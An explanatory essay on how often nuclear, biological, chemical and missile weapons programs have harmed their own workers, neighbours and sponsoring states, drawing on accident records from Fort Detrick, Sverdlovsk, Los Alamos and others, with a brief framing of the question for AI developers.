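# How often dangerous technology programs harm their own creators first

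## What counts as a program harming its own creators first?

Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programs have killed some of their own staff in accidents, let poisons and pathogens escape into nearby towns, and lost secrets and materials to spies and employees. One reading of this history is that such programs usually harm their creators first, and an enemy later or not at all. That reading matters to governments that still run such programs and to companies developing artificial intelligence (AI), which test systems they do not fully understand and hold secrets that others want.

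The American and Soviet biological weapons programs make the reading look plausible. The US Army began building its main germ warfare laboratory at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick), Maryland, in 1943. American policy in the Second World War was to use such weapons only in retaliation, according to *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* (Franz, Parrott and Takafuji), and President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Alison Young's *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) counts more than 145 confirmed infections among the laboratory's workers between 1943 and 1950, with no recorded deaths in those years. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths after anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Neither country is confirmed to have used its biological weapons on an enemy in war. As far as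 anyone has shown, accidents in these two programs sickened or killed only people on the programs' own side.

Whether that amounts to "harming the creators first" depends on who the creators are and on what "first" means.

### Who the creators are

In the narrowest sense, "creators" are the staff who do the work, including scientists, technicians, soldiers and contractors. A wider sense adds neighbors, the people who live or work close enough for an escaped hazard to reach them. The widest sense also includes the sponsor, the state or company that runs the program. A state is harmed when its citizens fall ill or a rival obtains its secrets, and a company when it loses money, data or control of its own systems.

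The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar distinction in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of it, Perrow separated the risk to operators from the risks to passengers, bystanders and future generations. These categories cover only groups of people and leave out the sponsor. Weapons programs require a category that includes the sponsor, because a theft of bomb designs may injure nobody and still seriously harm the state.

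At Sverdlovsk, a count limited to staff would include only a handful of the victims, but one that also covered neighbors would include nearly all of them. Meselson and colleagues worked out where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the week of the escape. These are not the same people as the 66 who died, because the group includes some survivors. Only six of the patients lived or worked in Compound 19, the facility from which the spores came, and some of those six may not have been staff, since about 5,000 people had apartments there. Most of the others lived or worked downwind, in an adjoining army base, a district of small houses and a ceramics factory. The staff figure is less certain than the rest because the team held no interviews inside Compound 19.

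The widest sense is biased because it counts accidents in state programs as self-harm more readily than accidents in company programs. A state usually puts its laboratories on its own soil, so almost anyone hurt in an accident will be a citizen, and the accident will almost always count as harm to the sponsor. A company has no citizens, so if its test damages a stranger's property on another continent, the stranger is an outsider and the company is harmed only through its legal bills and reputation.

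Claims that a program harms its own creators often don't specify whether "creators" means the scientists or the sponsor. Shulman (2020), in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?*, argues that a state developing pandemic weapons with historical safety standards would endanger itself much more than it could help itself. This claim is about the sponsor, and could be true even if the program's vaccinated scientists were unharmed.

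### Which events count

Self-inflicted harm is damage to a program's staff, its neighbors, or the state or company that runs it, caused by the program's own accident, release, or loss of material or secrets. An accident is an unintended event during the work, such as a needle going through a glove. A release is the escape of a hazard past the barriers meant to hold it, whether or not anyone is hurt. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) compiles 71 incidents, including a diagnostic testing exercise that sent H2N2 influenza to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world in 2004 and 2005. That counts as a release even though nobody caught the virus.

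Theft is the deliberate taking of material, designs or software without permission. The thief may be an outsider or an insider, someone with authorized access such as an employee, a contractor or a visiting scientist. Insiders can also misuse things they are authorized to handle. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and Manheim and Lewis point out that the attack depended on access to samples in a research laboratory and on skills acquired there. The letters harmed people far from the laboratory, so this case counts as harm to the creators only if the United States is considered one of the creators.

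These terms also apply to AI developers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so taking them without permission is theft in much the same sense as taking a weapon design. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting real systems. If a model inside a sandbox acts on real systems anyway, that counts as a release.

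The definition excludes deliberate exposure, though some cases are uncomfortable to leave out. Operation Whitecoat, in which Army volunteers took part in infection and vaccine studies at Fort Detrick, is easy to exclude. The Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) reports no deaths or lasting injuries among the volunteers. It is harder to exclude the San Francisco test of September 1950, when the military sprayed two species of bacteria over the Bay Area to see how vulnerable a city would be to attack. Its experts considered the bacteria harmless. According to Franz and colleagues, infections with one of the species rose over the next few years in communities that the tests had covered. The military called this a coincidence, but many civilian doctors disagreed. The family of one person who died sued the government and lost because the court treated the decision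 to spray as part of national defense planning. The episode does not count as a release, because the military sprayed the bacteria on purpose and nothing escaped a barrier, but it may have killed an American. Counts of accidents and releases therefore leave out some of the harm these programs did to their own side.

### Three meanings of "first"

A program can harm its creators "first" in three senses. The earliest person it harms may be one of its creators. It may harm a creator before it is used against an enemy. A program that injured prisoners in experiments, then its own technicians, then enemy soldiers would meet this definition but not the previous one. Finally, its creators may suffer most of the harm it ever does.

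The American atomic bomb program of the Second World War harmed its own workers before it harmed the enemy, but the workers suffered only a small share of the total harm. Some died in accidents before August 1945, when the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed tens of thousands of people within days.

Japan's wartime biological program also fails on share, even without a single decisive attack. Staff at Unit 731, its center in occupied Manchuria, experimented on prisoners. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* puts the number of Chinese people killed by the program's anthrax experiments alone in the thousands. Accidents would have had to harm an enormous number of staff to outweigh those deaths.

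Share of harm is the most dramatic of the three meanings and the easiest to misread. It depends mostly on whether anyone used the weapon, which has more to do with war and politics than with safety. If a program's weapon is never used and its only casualty is a burned technician, 100 percent of its harm fell on its creators. The American and Soviet biological programs score high on this measure largely because their weapons stayed in storage. Had either country used them in a major war, the same accidents would have been a small fraction of the total harm, even with laboratories that were no safer.

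### Why being hurt earliest proves little

One objection to the idea that programs harm their own creators first is that this order is almost automatic, because staff handle a hazard before anyone else does. For example, a disease culture that has not left the building cannot infect anyone outside it.

In microbiology, the first laboratory infection with a new pathogen has often come with its discovery and isolation, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011). The report dates the first recorded laboratory infections with cholera to 1894, with brucellosis to 1897 and with glanders, a disease of horses, to 1898. All of them came from pipettes, syringes or needles, and none involved a weapons program. The pattern extends beyond germs. *Approaches to Safe Nanotechnology* (2009), a guide from NIOSH, the US agency for research on workplace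 safety, notes that for any material under development, data on its health effects in exposed workers are largely unavailable. Workers are therefore exposed to the material before its effects on them are understood.

The objection succeeds against "earliest in time", and mostly against "before any use", because use comes only after years of development. Careful and reckless programs will both tend to pass these tests. The order of events is the same in a program that has a single mild infection in its first year and one that has an infection every month for a decade.

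The objection doesn't settle how often creators were hurt, how badly, or who else was hurt with them. Staff are the most exposed people, but they are often also the best protected. Detrick made immunization compulsory for laboratory workers, examined them every year and paid for their treatment. Neighbors have no such protection and may not know they are at risk. In 1971, a smallpox outbreak that Shulman attributes to Soviet weapons testing at the Aral Sea infected ten people outside the program and killed the three who were unvaccinated.

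Harm can also spread from a program's staff to the public. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, warns that a worker with an undetected or unreported infection can carry the disease into the community. An illness that looks like a purely internal accident may affect outsiders within days, and if the agent is contagious, the number of outsiders at risk has no fixed limit. This is a reason to track staff infections even when everyone recovers.

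### Base rates and their denominators

Estimating how often programs hurt their creators requires a base rate, not just a list of accidents. A base rate is how often an event happened in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class, and it is used as a starting estimate for a new case. Every rate also needs a denominator, called the exposure, which can be the number of programs, worker-years, test runs, or facility-years (one facility operating for one year).

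Suppose that ten programs operated facilities for a combined 400 facility-years, and that three of the programs had one serious accident each. The base rate is 30 percent per program, or about one accident per 133 facility-years. Both figures are correct, but they lead to different forecasts. For a new program that plans to run two facilities for five years, the rate per program implies a 30 percent chance of a serious accident, while the rate per facility-year implies about 7 percent. For a program with twenty facilities running for ten years, the rate per facility-year implies one or two accidents, so 30 percent looks far too low.

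Real data raise the same difficulty. Shulman quotes two American estimates that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby gave for infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. One data set has 4 infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The other has 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or roughly one for every 100 full-time worker-years. A laboratory with five full-time workers would have an infection about every 500 years at the first rate and about every 20 years at the second. The data sets differ in how infections were reported and what counted as exposure, and a forecaster who picks one without noticing the other could be wrong by a factor of 25.

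Shulman then applies the worker rate to the Soviet biological program over 20 years. This gives 2,000 expected infections if only its 10,000 or so scientists faced comparable risks, and 10,000 if a total staff of 50,000 did. Both figures assume that American research laboratories are a suitable reference class for a secret Soviet weapons program, but Shulman suggests that Soviet safety may have been worse.

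Even a long list of incidents supplies only the numerator of an accident rate. Manheim and Lewis describe their list of 71 incidents as a lower bound on the historical rate even for the United States, and think it may miss far more elsewhere. Workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing their funding, and a state that breaks the treaty banning biological weapons has reason to hide an accident. If few incidents were missing, 71 would be alarming over a few hundred laboratory-years of work but reassuring over several million.

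## How often did nuclear weapons and missile programs kill their own people?

Nuclear programs killed their own people many times, but rarely with radiation and never nearly as many as died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Missile programs had fewer but larger disasters. Both killed fewer of their staff over time, mostly because they moved people away from the hazard.

### Before August 1945

The earliest known accident in a reactor project happened in Germany. In 1941 and 1942, Werner Heisenberg, Robert Döpel and colleagues at the University of Leipzig built test assemblies from layers of uranium powder and heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Their fourth assembly had begun to multiply neutrons when hydrogen and oxygen collected inside it. According to the encyclopedia article *Haigerloch atomic pile*, the uranium powder caught fire and the whole apparatus burned, but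 nobody was hurt. Arnold (2014), in *Zu einem autobiographischen Brief von Robert Doepel an Fritz Stratmann*, dates the fire to 23 June 1942 and writes that it ended Leipzig's part in the German uranium project.

The Leipzig fire was chemical, and no assembly anywhere sustained a chain reaction until Enrico Fermi's reactor did so in Chicago that December. Some writers therefore stretch the term when they call the fire the first reactor accident. It counts as self-inflicted harm only because the program lost its equipment.

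The first deaths in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, came from building work. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *Deaths in Los Alamos During the Manhattan Project* lists 24 accidental deaths between February 1943 and August 1946 at the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The first was Estevan Roches, a bulldozer driver killed by a falling boulder while widening the road to the site. Thirteen of the 24 died before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, none of them from radiation. They include a laborer buried when a ditch collapsed, a soldier shot by a colleague who was cleaning a rifle, and a ten-year-old boy who drowned in a pond.

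An explosion at a pilot plant in the Philadelphia Navy Yard killed two chemical engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, on 2 September 1944. The plant was testing thermal diffusion, which separates lighter from heavier uranium by holding uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound, between a hot surface and a cold one. Bragg was trying to clear a blocked pipe when the explosion sent a cloud of the compound over much of the yard, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*. The explosion also injured Arnold Kramish, a young soldier who was beside them. He was one of ten enlisted men who had volunteered in late August for a job that their superiors called very dangerous but otherwise barely explained (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2013). Uranium hexafluoride forms hydrofluoric acid when it meets water, so scalding steam and acid endangered the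 men more than radiation did.

The Manhattan Project's two largest production sites, Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries from January 1943 to June 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 54 of the dead were construction workers. The project claimed an injury rate 62 percent below that of private industry. Wellerstein (2015), in *How to die at Los Alamos*, estimates that about half of the project's roughly 500,000 employees worked in construction, which explains why so many deaths involved ditches, trucks and heavy machinery.

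The Manhattan Project's death toll up to August 1945 reflects the hazards of wartime construction far more than the dangers of a new technology. A dam or shipyard of the same size would also have killed some of its workers.

### The first deaths from a chain reaction

Radiation from the bombs was killing people in Japan before a chain reaction killed anyone at Los Alamos.

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after experiments with the same plutonium core. A mass of plutonium goes critical, meaning its chain reaction sustains itself, when enough of its neutrons cause further fissions instead of escaping. Surrounding the metal with material that reflects neutrons back brings it closer to that point. The experimenters added reflecting material by hand and watched counters to see how close the core was.

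On 21 August 1945 Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around the core, with only a security guard nearby. The counters showed that one more brick would take the assembly past critical. As he pulled his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the pile. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had received a dose of about 510 rem, enough to kill most people without intensive treatment. He died within a month. The guard received about a tenth of that dose.

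Los Alamos responded with a rule against doing hazardous experiments alone. Slotin's experiment on 21 May 1946 complied with it. He was showing a colleague, Alvin Graves, how to lower a beryllium shell over the core, and he held one edge of the shell up with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin flipped it off almost at once, but he received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The rule had put more people in range, and seven others received doses of 37 to 360 rem.

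Malenfant's *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (1996) reprints a report by Raemer Schreiber, who was working in the same room. Slotin had offered to do the demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if it took two minutes but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He was joking, as everyone there trusted Slotin's judgment. Schreiber defended Slotin against any charge of criminal negligence, pointing out that the instruments were running and that nobody present had objected. Malenfant blames the managers, who had not required effective safety controls even after seeing three earlier accidents with similar experiments.

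The laboratory's deputy director, Darol Froman, then stopped all assembly by hand until the work could be done remotely. Los Alamos built a new facility a quarter of a mile from its control room and ran the first remote experiment there on 13 April 1947, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Lest We Forget*.

### Sixty criticality accidents

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), from Los Alamos and four Russian institutes, is the fullest account of such accidents. It describes 60 that happened between 1945 and 1999. Of these, 22 happened in process plants, where workers purify, convert or recover nuclear material without intending it to go critical. The other 38 happened in experiments and research reactors, where operators approach or reach criticality on purpose. The table shows the number of accidents and deaths by country.

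| Country | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Russia, including the Soviet period | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Yugoslavia | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Argentina | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain, Canada, France and Belgium | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 38 | 21 |

Some of these accidents happened outside weapons programs. The Japanese plant, for example, made reactor fuel, and several of the research reactors were civilian. The list also depends on what governments disclose. The previous edition, from 1989, included none of the 19 Russian accidents, which make up nearly a third of those now known.

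In the process plants, people usually caused the accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind each of the 22 accidents, and equipment failure was never more than a minor factor. In July 1964, an operator at a recovery plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, mistook a correctly labeled bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a weak one and emptied it into a tank too wide to hold it safely. He received about 10,000 rad, roughly twenty times Daghlian's dose, and died 49 hours later. The plant had been running for 131 days without a visit from its regulator.

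Process accidents became much rarer after the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union had eleven between 1953 and 1968, but it and Russia had two between 1969 and 1999. The United States had six between 1958 and 1964 and one in the next 35 years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American accident to 1978 and the last one reported anywhere to 1999.

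McLaughlin and colleagues credit several changes. Plants replaced wide tanks with narrow ones, from which more neutrons escape, so a mistake with the contents was less likely to start a chain reaction. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95 percent of their vessels. Managers also hired specialists to prevent accidental chain reactions. From the late 1950s, experts published data and standards that every plant could use. Plant owners later gained a financial motive to prevent accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society, an accident since the mid-1970s has tended to shut a plant for a very long time, and sometimes permanently.

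Accidents may have fallen partly because less work was being done. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and began closing its plutonium reactors the same year, so the drop in accidents per year exaggerates how much safer the work became there. The Soviet figures are better evidence that the work became safer, because the Soviet Union kept making weapons material on a large scale into the 1980s while its accident rate fell just as far.

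### What distance changed

Remote handling saved lives but did not prevent accidents. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos had eight more criticality accidents in experiments and research reactors between 1949 and 1962. None killed anyone, though one in February 1957 severely damaged the equipment. Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site, recalled in a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues that the person at the controls during the first of the eight exclaimed "a disaster!" The operators were a quarter of a mile away and were unharmed.

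In December 1958, a criticality accident killed an operator at the same laboratory's plutonium recovery plant, where workers did not have that protection. They stood next to the tanks and relied on procedures for safety.

Not every laboratory learned the lesson, either. In June 1997 an experimenter at Sarov, a Russian weapons center, was assembling a uranium core by hand when a piece of its copper reflector dropped into place. He died within three days. Daghlian had died after a similar accident 52 years earlier.

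The American survey *Criticality Accidents* covers 25 events in the country's atomic energy program. Nine took place behind heavy shielding and three at sites far from staff. A rate based on all 25 measures how often control of a reaction failed, but an injury rate also depends on whether anyone was nearby.

In the American program as a whole, ordinary industrial accidents killed far more people than radiation did. The Atomic Energy Commission and its wartime predecessor recorded 321 accidental deaths among staff and contractors over 32 years, six of them from nuclear causes. They also reported 19,225 lost-time injuries, or 2.75 per million hours worked. That implies about 7 billion hours of work, or 3.5 million full-time worker-years. Accidents of all kinds therefore killed roughly 9 people per 100,000 worker-years, and nuclear causes killed about one per 580,000.

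These rates omit illnesses that develop slowly, which may well have killed more workers than accidents did. Since 2001 the United States has compensated tens of thousands of former nuclear weapons workers, or their survivors, for cancers and other diseases linked to their jobs. Nobody can tell which of those cancers would have occurred anyway, so it is hard to estimate a death toll from the compensated cases.

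### Explosions, fires and fallout

Four larger accidents harmed different groups of people. The explosion near Kyshtym, in the Urals, on 29 September 1957 mainly harmed people living nearby. A cooling system failed at Mayak, the main Soviet plutonium plant, and a tank of radioactive waste overheated and blew up. The chemical explosion spread radioactive contamination over an area where about 270,000 people lived, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 of them. There are no confirmed deaths from the explosion itself. Estimates of later cancers are unreliable, partly because Soviet secrecy delayed open study for decades and partly because Mayak had already exposed many of the same communities by dumping waste into the Techa River.

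Less than two weeks later, a fire broke out at Windscale, in northwest England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. Workers pushed burning fuel out of the reactor and finally put out the fire with water, which risked an explosion. Radioactive iodine settled on pastures, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. Nobody died at the time. Estimates of the cancer cases that the release would eventually cause range from a few dozen to about 240, far too few to detect among the cancers the region would have had anyway.

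Castle Bravo is harder to classify because the explosion was deliberate but the scale of the fallout was an accident, and few of the victims were creators in any ordinary sense. The United States detonated this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers had misjudged one of the fuel's ingredients, and it exploded with about 15 megatons of force instead of the expected 6 or so. Fallout reached some 240 islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The islanders lived in a territory that the United States administered for the United Nations, and the fishermen had no connection with the program. The boat's radio operator died that September, although doctors disagreed about how far radiation was responsible.

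The explosion of SL-1, an experimental Army reactor in Idaho, killed the three military operators working on it and nobody else. On the night of 3 January 1961 they were preparing it to restart after maintenance. One of them apparently pulled the central control rod out by hand, too far and too fast. Power surged within milliseconds, and the resulting steam explosion threw the reactor vessel about nine feet into the air. Two of the operators died immediately and the third two hours later. Nobody has established why the rod came out so far. SL-1 was a prototype power plant for remote bases, so it was part of a military nuclear program but not of weapons production. The 21 deaths in the table already include these three.

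### Thirty-two accidents with American bombs

Once the weapons existed, moving them killed more Americans than chain reactions did. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, compiled in the winter of 1980–81, describes 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980. Its definition of an accident covers fires, non-nuclear explosions, contamination, lost weapons and danger to the public. None of the accidents produced even a partial nuclear explosion.

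The entries that give numbers add up to 61 deaths. Two more record the loss of whole aircraft crews but don't give their size, and a third, from the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, remains classified. Its date fits the sinking of the submarine *Scorpion*, which had 99 men aboard. All but one of the 61 died in connection with aircraft accidents, and most of those crashes would have been just as deadly with an ordinary cargo. The clearest exception was in August 1950, when a bomber crashed on takeoff in California and the conventional explosive in its bomb went off while crews fought the fire. The crash and the blast together killed 19 people, including rescuers.

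Thirty-one of the 32 accidents happened by the end of 1968, and only one in the following twelve years. The drop coincided with the end of routine flights by bombers carrying nuclear weapons, not with any sudden improvement in bomber safety. Until 1968 the Air Force kept some of these armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen and scattering radioactive material. Two years later another crashed near Thule, Greenland. The Department of Defense says the flights ended because of the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack.

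Other official counts are far higher, largely because they include less serious events. Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) describes a declassified Defense Atomic Support Agency list, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, which covers about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. The list includes reports from civilian organizations and contractors as well as the armed services. Schlosser, a journalist, calls some of its entries trivial and others very serious. Nextgov's *Author Says Pentagon Underreported Nuclear-Weapon Accidents* (2013) reports that a study ordered by Sandia, a weapons laboratory, found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. The study counted weapons instead of events, so one fire in a storage building could add several to the total.

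Schlosser points out that the official list of nuclear weapons accidents omits one that meets the official definition. In January 1961, a fighter at the Lakenheath air base in England dropped its fuel tanks on the runway, and the fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note that the official count rose from 17 in 1968 to 32 by 1980 but still left out four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, often because the bomb's nuclear core was stored separately.

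A death count also gives little idea of how bad the worst of these accidents could have been. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, three of the eight crew died and two hydrogen bombs fell. Schlosser told Drollette that one bomb went through all but the last of its arming steps, and that a simple switch prevented the explosion. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. A nuclear explosion there could have killed more Americans than every accident in this section combined.

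### Missiles

The worst missile accident happened at the Soviet launch site at Baikonur on 24 October 1960. Engineers were repairing a prototype of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile, on the launch pad while it was full of fuel. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch soon and sat close to the rocket while they worked. An electrical fault started the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it. The fire killed Nedelin and many of the engineers. Counts of the dead range from 78 to more than 120. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

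The deadliest American case is not on the list of 32. On 9 August 1965, a fire broke out in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, while contractors were upgrading it. Fifty-three of them died, mostly from smoke and lack of oxygen. That is almost as many deaths as the official summaries count for all 32 accidents. The missile was in the silo, but the Air Force had removed its warhead, so the fire did not count as an accident "involving nuclear weapons".

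In September 1980, at another Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket. It bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the site, then sent in a team of specialists. About eight and a half hours after the puncture, the fuel vapor exploded, killing one team member and injuring 21 other Air Force personnel. The blast threw the warhead out of the silo, and crews recovered it intact.

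A leak of toxic propellant had also killed two airmen at a Titan II silo in Kansas in 1978. The United States kept 54 of these missiles on alert for most of two decades, or roughly 1,100 silo-years. There were three fatal accidents in that time, about one per 370 silo-years. They varied widely in severity, with a single fire causing 53 of the 56 deaths.

Such accidents continued after the Cold War. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American officials said the men had been recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea when its reactor underwent a chain reaction. Russia confirmed that the work involved a nuclear power source but gave few details.

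No country has fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile in war, so every death these missiles have caused was accidentally inflicted by their own programs or their own side. As with the American and Soviet biological weapons, that share is high because the weapons were not used in war, and it doesn't measure how safe the work was.

### Earliest and most

The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The sudden deaths among the programs' own people in this section total between 500 and 600, including all 321 from the American atomic energy program. That total leaves out deaths on submarines and in most Soviet industrial accidents, so the real number is higher. Even three times that total would be less than 2 percent of the lowest estimate for the two cities.

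Deaths from long-term illness make the comparison less certain. Uranium miners breathed radioactive gas for years, and thousands developed lung cancer, especially in the East German mines that supplied the Soviet program. Governments also exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, exposing people worldwide to fallout. One American government assessment suggested that this fallout might eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. That is roughly twenty times the number of sudden deaths counted here, and the tests were deliberate. Such estimates multiply very small doses by very large populations, so small changes in the assumed risk per dose change the total by thousands. Many of the people who lived closest to the explosions, in the Marshall Islands, Kazakhstan, Algeria and French Polynesia, had little or no say in the programs that exposed them.

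## Did chemical and biological weapons programs harm their makers before their enemies?

Most chemical and biological weapons programs with known accidents harmed at least one of their own staff before they harmed any enemy. Japan's biological program is the main exception, because its staff began by infecting prisoners. Once the weapons were used, most of the people they killed were outsiders.

The quality of the evidence varies. The American laboratory at Fort Detrick kept medical files on its workers. Several well-known details about the Soviet biological program depend on *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek. Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the program, before he moved to the United States. Historians can't check most of his account against Russian military archives, which remain closed.

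### Gas in the First World War

An explosion in a Berlin laboratory on 17 December 1914 killed the chemist Otto Sackur, and his colleague Gerhard Just lost his right hand. Fritz Haber, who ran the laboratory and soon led Germany's work on poison gas, had left the room shortly before. Four months later, on 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the war. The attack reportedly killed about 1,000 Allied soldiers and injured 5,000 (Friedrich and James 2017, *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*).

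Sackur's death is a weaker example than the dates suggest. He died from the blast, not from poison. The three chemists were looking for a shell filling that would be both an irritant and a propellant, and *Fritz Haber and His Institute* (Ertl, 2017) places the accident in the institute's early work on explosives, before it turned to gas. Both armies had also already tried chemicals on the battlefield, with little effect. French troops fired grenades containing an irritant in August 1914, and German troops used a sneezing powder that autumn.

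Haber himself is a better example of a maker harmed before the enemy. On 2 April 1915, twenty days before the attack at Ypres, a small test cloud of chlorine seriously injured him and Max Bauer, the officer who had probably first proposed chemical weapons to the German high command. Both men returned to their work on gas.

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers on all sides in the First World War and injured 1.3 million, according to a count that Friedrich and James cite. Nobody made a similar count for the factories, but injuries there were common. A British mustard gas plant opened at Avonmouth, near Bristol, in 1918, and its medical officer reported about 1,400 illnesses among some 1,100 workers in six months. Few of the workers died. Germany had introduced mustard gas in July 1917, so it had been injuring British soldiers for months before British workers were injured making it. This can easily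 happen when a country copies a rival's weapon.

Gas also injured the troops who released it. During the British army's first gas attack, at Loos in September 1915, some of the gas drifted back and injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, few of them fatally.

### Nerve agents and the ship at Bari

Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun in December 1936. It was the first of the nerve agents, poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. Within weeks it had poisoned Schrader and an assistant, who took about three weeks to recover.

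Germany then built a tabun factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland. Historians usually cite more than 300 accidents before production began in 1942, and at least ten deaths among the workers over the next two and a half years. The toll may have been higher, because the site also used concentration camp prisoners, whose deaths the managers had little reason to investigate. Although those prisoners worked inside the plant, they were more the program's victims than its creators.

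Germany never used tabun in the war. Iraq was the first to use it in battle, against Iranian troops in 1984, nearly half a century after tabun poisoned Schrader.

The deadliest incident involving American chemical weapons in the Second World War harmed the Allies themselves. On 2 December 1943, German aircraft bombed the harbor at Bari, in southern Italy, and sank the *John Harvey*, an American cargo ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The mustard mixed with oil on the water, and sailors swam through it. Most of the doctors who treated them did not know what was causing the burns, so many patients lay for hours in contaminated clothes. Military hospitals recorded more than 600 mustard casualties and 83 deaths. Nobody made a reliable count of civilian casualties.

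Bari counts as a release, but the ship would probably have unloaded safely if the Germans had not attacked, so the case is weak evidence about how often chemical weapons leak on their own. It is better evidence of the harm caused by secrecy, which kept the doctors from learning that the ship carried mustard gas.

In 1987 a ventilation fault at a Moscow institute exposed the chemist Andrei Zheleznyakov to a nerve agent he was testing, one of a new Soviet family now known as Novichok. He survived with lasting nerve and liver damage, could no longer work, and died about five years later. This account rests on the testimony of Zheleznyakov, who spoke to journalists in 1992, and his colleague Vil Mirzayanov. The first outsiders reported to have died from this type of poison were a Russian banker, Ivan Kivelidi, and his secretary, in 1995. In 2018 an attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury,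 England, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to him.

### Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick left fuller health records than any other biological weapons program, but its infection totals still disagree. In a January 1946 statement reprinted by Franz and colleagues, the War Department publicly reported only 60 proven infections needing treatment and 159 other accidental exposures, and credited "extraordinary precautions". Young's *Pandora's Gamble* reports that infections had passed 145 by 1950. USAMRIID, the Army research institute that took over at Fort Detrick, counts 452 infections for the whole offensive program from 1943 to 1969, or about 16 a year. *Germs*, a 2001 book by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, gives 456.

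A lower figure comes from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010). Its list of infections by decade adds up to 375 for the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. The list is incomplete, because it leaves out one of the program's three fatal infections.

In the U.S. biological weapons program, anthrax killed William Boyles, a microbiologist, in 1951 and Joel Willard, an electrician, in 1958. Albert Nickel, an animal caretaker, died of Bolivian hemorrhagic fever in 1964. Two of the three were support staff, so a count limited to scientists would include only one death. According to *Germs*, the program also largely barred women from the work after two of them gave birth to babies with severe defects, and both babies died. The usual total of three deaths does not include the babies.

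Three of the 452 infections were fatal, less than 1 percent, partly because of good medical care and partly because of the choice of diseases. The Army was interested in Q fever, which one of the program's senior scientists caught, because it disables people but rarely kills them.

The files also show which precautions worked. Long-sleeved gowns and taped gloves accounted for much of the decline in skin anthrax. The laboratory had 23 cases in 1944 and 1945 but only two between 1948 and 1952, according to the National Research Council's 2011 report. Around 1950, Fort Detrick introduced safety cabinets, enclosures that draw air away from the worker and filter it. Glanders infections also fell, although there was no vaccine for the disease.

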